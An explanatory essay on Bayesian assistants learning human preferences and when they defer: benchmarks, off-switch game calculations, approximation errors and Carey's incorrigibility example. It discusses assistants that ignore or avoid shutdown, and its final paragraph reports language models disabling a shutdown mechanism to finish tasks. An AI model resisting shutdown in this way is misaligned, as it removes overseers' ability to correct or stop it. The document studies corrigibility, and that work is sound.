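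Another language model breaks the true and inferred preferences into separate requirements and compares them. The F1 score combines the share of the model's requirements that are right with the share of the user's requirements that it found:

| Model | F1, all past conversations | F1, only relevant conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
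| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 76.3 |

The difference between the columns shows that much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant evidence. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, 86% of the errors came from using a preference that belonged to another context. When the models were given the true preference, nearly all of them satisfied it well. The main limit here was inferring the preference, unlike in Gemma's flight recommendations. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

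Later work on two other benchmarks also suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the problem. In *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Ke, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on PersonaMem and PrefEval, which require answers that fit a user's preferences, as shown in long conversation histories. When Qwen2.5-7B read the raw history, its average accuracy was 30.5%. Retrieving the passages most similar to the question raised this to 41.9%, and a trained memory that connects past conversations differently for each new question raised it to 72.3%. For Gemma3-4B, the trained memory improved accuracy from 33.3% to 66.2%.

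CUPID comes closer to open-ended value learning than the flight task does, but the preferences it tests are still requirements for a particular piece of work. How someone wants their instructions laid out is weak evidence of how they would weigh honesty against kindness, or their own comfort against a stranger's. Open-ended tests are also harder to interpret, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for them. Researchers can check whether a model's best guess is right, as in the shopping task, but not whether the model gives the alternatives the right probabilities.

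## How errors in the beliefs affect caution and deference

A wrong belief does not always lead to a wrong decision, so premise 5 depends on which errors an approximation makes. Suppose the off-switch game now includes a penalty of 0.05 for interrupting the person. An action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 0.20 on average. If the assistant asks first, the person allows the action only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55.

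Suppose an approximation puts the probability at 0.99 instead of 0.6. The assistant then rates acting at 0.98 and asking at 0.94, so it acts. Acting is actually worth only 0.20, which is 0.35 less than asking.

A smaller error would have cost nothing. The assistant skips the question only if it gives the action more than a 95% chance of being good. A belief of 0.9 would also be far too confident, but the assistant would still ask. In general, if a bad action loses L and a question costs c, the assistant acts without asking when

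p > 1 − c/L

If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −1, the threshold would be 0.9995. Higher stakes make the assistant more likely to ask, but they also make its decision depend on very small probabilities, which a rough approximation can easily miss.

The same thing happens when the action's value could be any number. If the assistant in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game has a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of letting a rational human decide is

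σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, the advantage is 0.083, which justifies a question that costs 0.05. If an approximation halves σ, the advantage falls to 0.004 and the assistant stops asking.

The original game put no penalty on asking questions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this assumption and two others, that the human is rational and that the game lasts one round. In a longer game, a shutdown also ends the assistant's chance to learn and act later, which gives it a reason to avoid being shut down.

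### Which approximations understate uncertainty

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* tests premise 5 most directly. In 1,000 simulated games, the assistant received 30 noisy comparisons from the human, approximated the posterior in one of four ways, and then chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. It never deferred when it kept only the single most probable utility function. The other three methods, which ranged from fitting a bell curve around the posterior's peak to sampling from the full posterior, led to similar decisions. Sampling from the full posterior came closest to the optimal decisions.

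This is evidence against premise 5, because most of the deference remained even with the crude bell curve. But the problems were small, and the game assumes that the assistant knows the distribution from which the human's utility was drawn, which is unlikely in real applications, according to the paper.

Variational methods can do worse if they treat the parts of θ as independent, because they can then underestimate the variance. *Beyond prediction* (2015) derives this for a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ. The usual method gives weight k a variance of 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ, which is never more than the true variance and is smaller whenever the weight is correlated with others. If two weights each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

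Correlations like this arise when the evidence cannot separate two motives, such as the commuter's love of scenery and hatred of lorries. Choosing a scenic road without lorries reveals roughly how much the two weights add up to, but very little about the difference between them. With the numbers above, the variances are:

| What the assistant has to judge | Depends on | True variance | Approximate variance |
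|---|---|---|---|
| A scenic road without lorries | Sum of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| A scenic road with lorries against a dull one without | Difference between the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The assistant is therefore too unsure about the kind of road it has often seen the commuter choose, and far too sure about a trade-off it has never seen them make. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that the first error is general in linear regression with a standard prior, where the approximation on average overstates the uncertainty of predictions for inputs like the training data.

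In an extreme case with 1,024 weights and data that varied in only one direction, the model's predictions were almost as uncertain as they had been without any data. An assistant with this problem would keep asking about familiar situations however much it had learned. Scaling down all the variances corrects this, but it makes the assistant even more overconfident in any unfamiliar situations where it already understates its uncertainty.

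A different fitting criterion helps only partly. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) shows that reversing the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives each weight its correct variance. In the example, both weights would have a variance of 1, so their difference would have a variance of 2, which is much better than 0.38 but still well below 3.8. The paper also proves that no approximation that treats correlated weights as independent can match both the variance of each weight and the overall spread of the posterior.

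Sampling has no such built-in bias if it runs for long enough, but a small sample can miss a rare disaster. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth +1 and a 1% chance of being worth −100. With 100 independent samples, the assistant has a 37% chance of never drawing the bad case. It would then rate acting at 1 and asking at 0.95, although acting is worth −0.01 on average. With 300 samples, the chance of missing the bad case falls to 5%. A random walk that is stuck on one peak of the posterior may miss the bad case for much longer.

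### Bounding the risk of a learned policy

Posterior samples can also show how badly a policy might turn out. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use them as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior, given some demonstrations.
2. For each sampled reward, calculate how much the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
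3. Sort the losses and choose one near the top as the bound.

With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest loss is a suitable upper bound for the 95th percentile. We can be 95% confident that the policy's loss is no greater than this bound with a posterior probability of at least 95%.

In 200 random grid worlds, the bound was at least as large as the true loss about 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as this one was after one. Brown and Niekum also compared three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving. A worst-case bound that did not account for which rewards were likely ranked a policy that tried to hit other cars above one that avoided them. The bound based on the posterior ranked all three correctly.

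*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the same calculation to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot plans with the most probable reward, but it estimates its risk in each state from the full set of samples. It asks the person what to do in the riskiest state, and stops asking once the risk is below a threshold in every state. An assistant can therefore plan with a point estimate and still ask useful questions, if it keeps the posterior to decide when to ask.

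The calculation can also be quick. In a test where the person criticised the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating, choosing a query took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for a method that calculates information gain. The slower method learned more from each query.

The formula behind these guarantees assumes independent samples, but each step of a random walk depends on the one before. The guarantees also require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Most importantly, the 95% is a probability under the assistant's posterior, so it applies to the actual person only if the assistant's prior and its model of the person are right.

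Brown and Niekum simulated a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time to test what happens when the human model is wrong. When the assistant assumed a β of 50, which treats the demonstrator as almost perfect, the bound was often lower than the true loss. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. With β = 50, more samples would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong bound.

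### Errors that exact computation does not fix

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the assistant computes its posterior exactly and still ignores the human. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The assistant can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the assistant value the risky path at 2 + 52θ.

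With the sign error, the risky path looks better whatever θ is, so nothing the human does can change the assistant's choice. In 5% of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the outcome is −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this loss because no outcome is worth more than 2.

Letting the human order a shutdown partway along the risky path does not help, because the faulty assistant expects more reward if it disobeys. Hard-coding the assistant to obey the order raises the achievable expected value to 0.9. But the problem returns if the assistant can take a route that avoids the place where the shutdown works.

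A shutdown button is meant for cases where something else has already failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being correct. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* correctly replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, although some are more fragile than others, but that doesn't remove this requirement.

Carey also links this kind of error to limited computation. An assistant could guard against unforeseen mistakes by being uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey calls reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions "quite intractable". Designers must therefore choose a smaller set of hypotheses, and may leave out the true one. Hadfield-Menell shows that if the assistant's model omits something the person cares about, the assistant can keep making mistakes however much evidence it receives.

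The human model can also make reasonable people look irrational. Someone who cannot compare two options but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person looks only partly rational to the assistant, which weakens its reason to defer to them. The paper points out that the preference data used to train language models usually has this problem, because annotators must pick one of two answers. Letting people say they cannot compare the options would avoid it.

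*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one at all. A posterior over utility functions represents only the first kind of uncertainty.

Even an assistant with a correct model and exact beliefs may not always defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files and knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system. Only the human knows which system the computer uses. The two cannot share what they know, and the action is worth:

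| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always waits for permission, the human's best response is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits for permission only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. The optimal plan therefore includes some loss of deference even without approximation.

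### Erring towards doubt

One reply to premise 5 is to make the assistant less certain than its calculations imply. In the first example, the assistant lost 0.35 by being overconfident. Suppose instead that the action has a 99% chance of being good but the assistant believes the chance is 60%. It asks a needless question and gets 0.94 instead of 0.98, a loss of 0.04. The gap between the two losses grows as mistakes become more harmful.

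But the losses from needless questions accumulate. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant was most useful when the spread of its belief matched that of the true posterior. Making it more uncertain gave it more reason to defer but made it less useful to the human, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Making an assistant less certain also cannot add a possibility that its model leaves out. In Carey's example, the faulty assistant prefers the risky path for both values of θ, so making it less sure of θ does not change its choice.

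Designers can instead make deference a separate requirement. Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks deference above the task reward. This kind of deference remains even if the system is overconfident about what the person wants. However, an assistant could obey a shutdown rule perfectly and still delete the wrong folder without asking, because the rule covers only shutdown.

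### A prior that nobody wrote down

If designers build a Bayesian assistant by hand, other people can at least read its prior and its model of humans. Nobody wrote down a pretrained language model's assumptions about human values, so people have to infer them by testing how it behaves.

One test of a model's beliefs is calibration. When the model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers an option, the person should prefer it in about 90% of such cases. In Samanta and colleagues' 2026 coin tests, the larger models were often too confident. In Cui and Lin's 2026 study, the negotiating model's written beliefs had little effect on its actions, so better calibration might not have made it more cautious.

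Calibration is also hardest to check for rare, very harmful outcomes, where it matters most. In the example with a possible loss of 100, the assistant should act without asking only if the chance of a bad outcome is below 1 in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 independent cases with no bad outcomes, and those cases would have to resemble the ones the assistant will face later.

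Testers can also look for values that the model effectively rules out. They can simulate a person with an unusual preference, give the model more and more evidence of it, and see whether its predictions change. If the predictions never change, the model either gives that preference almost no probability or fails to use the evidence. This test can only detect problems with preferences that testers think to try.

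A third option is to test deference directly. In an experiment described by Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting their next task would lead to their being shut down. Several models that are now old, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment does not show whether overconfidence about the user's wishes caused the resistance, so better calibration might not have prevented it.
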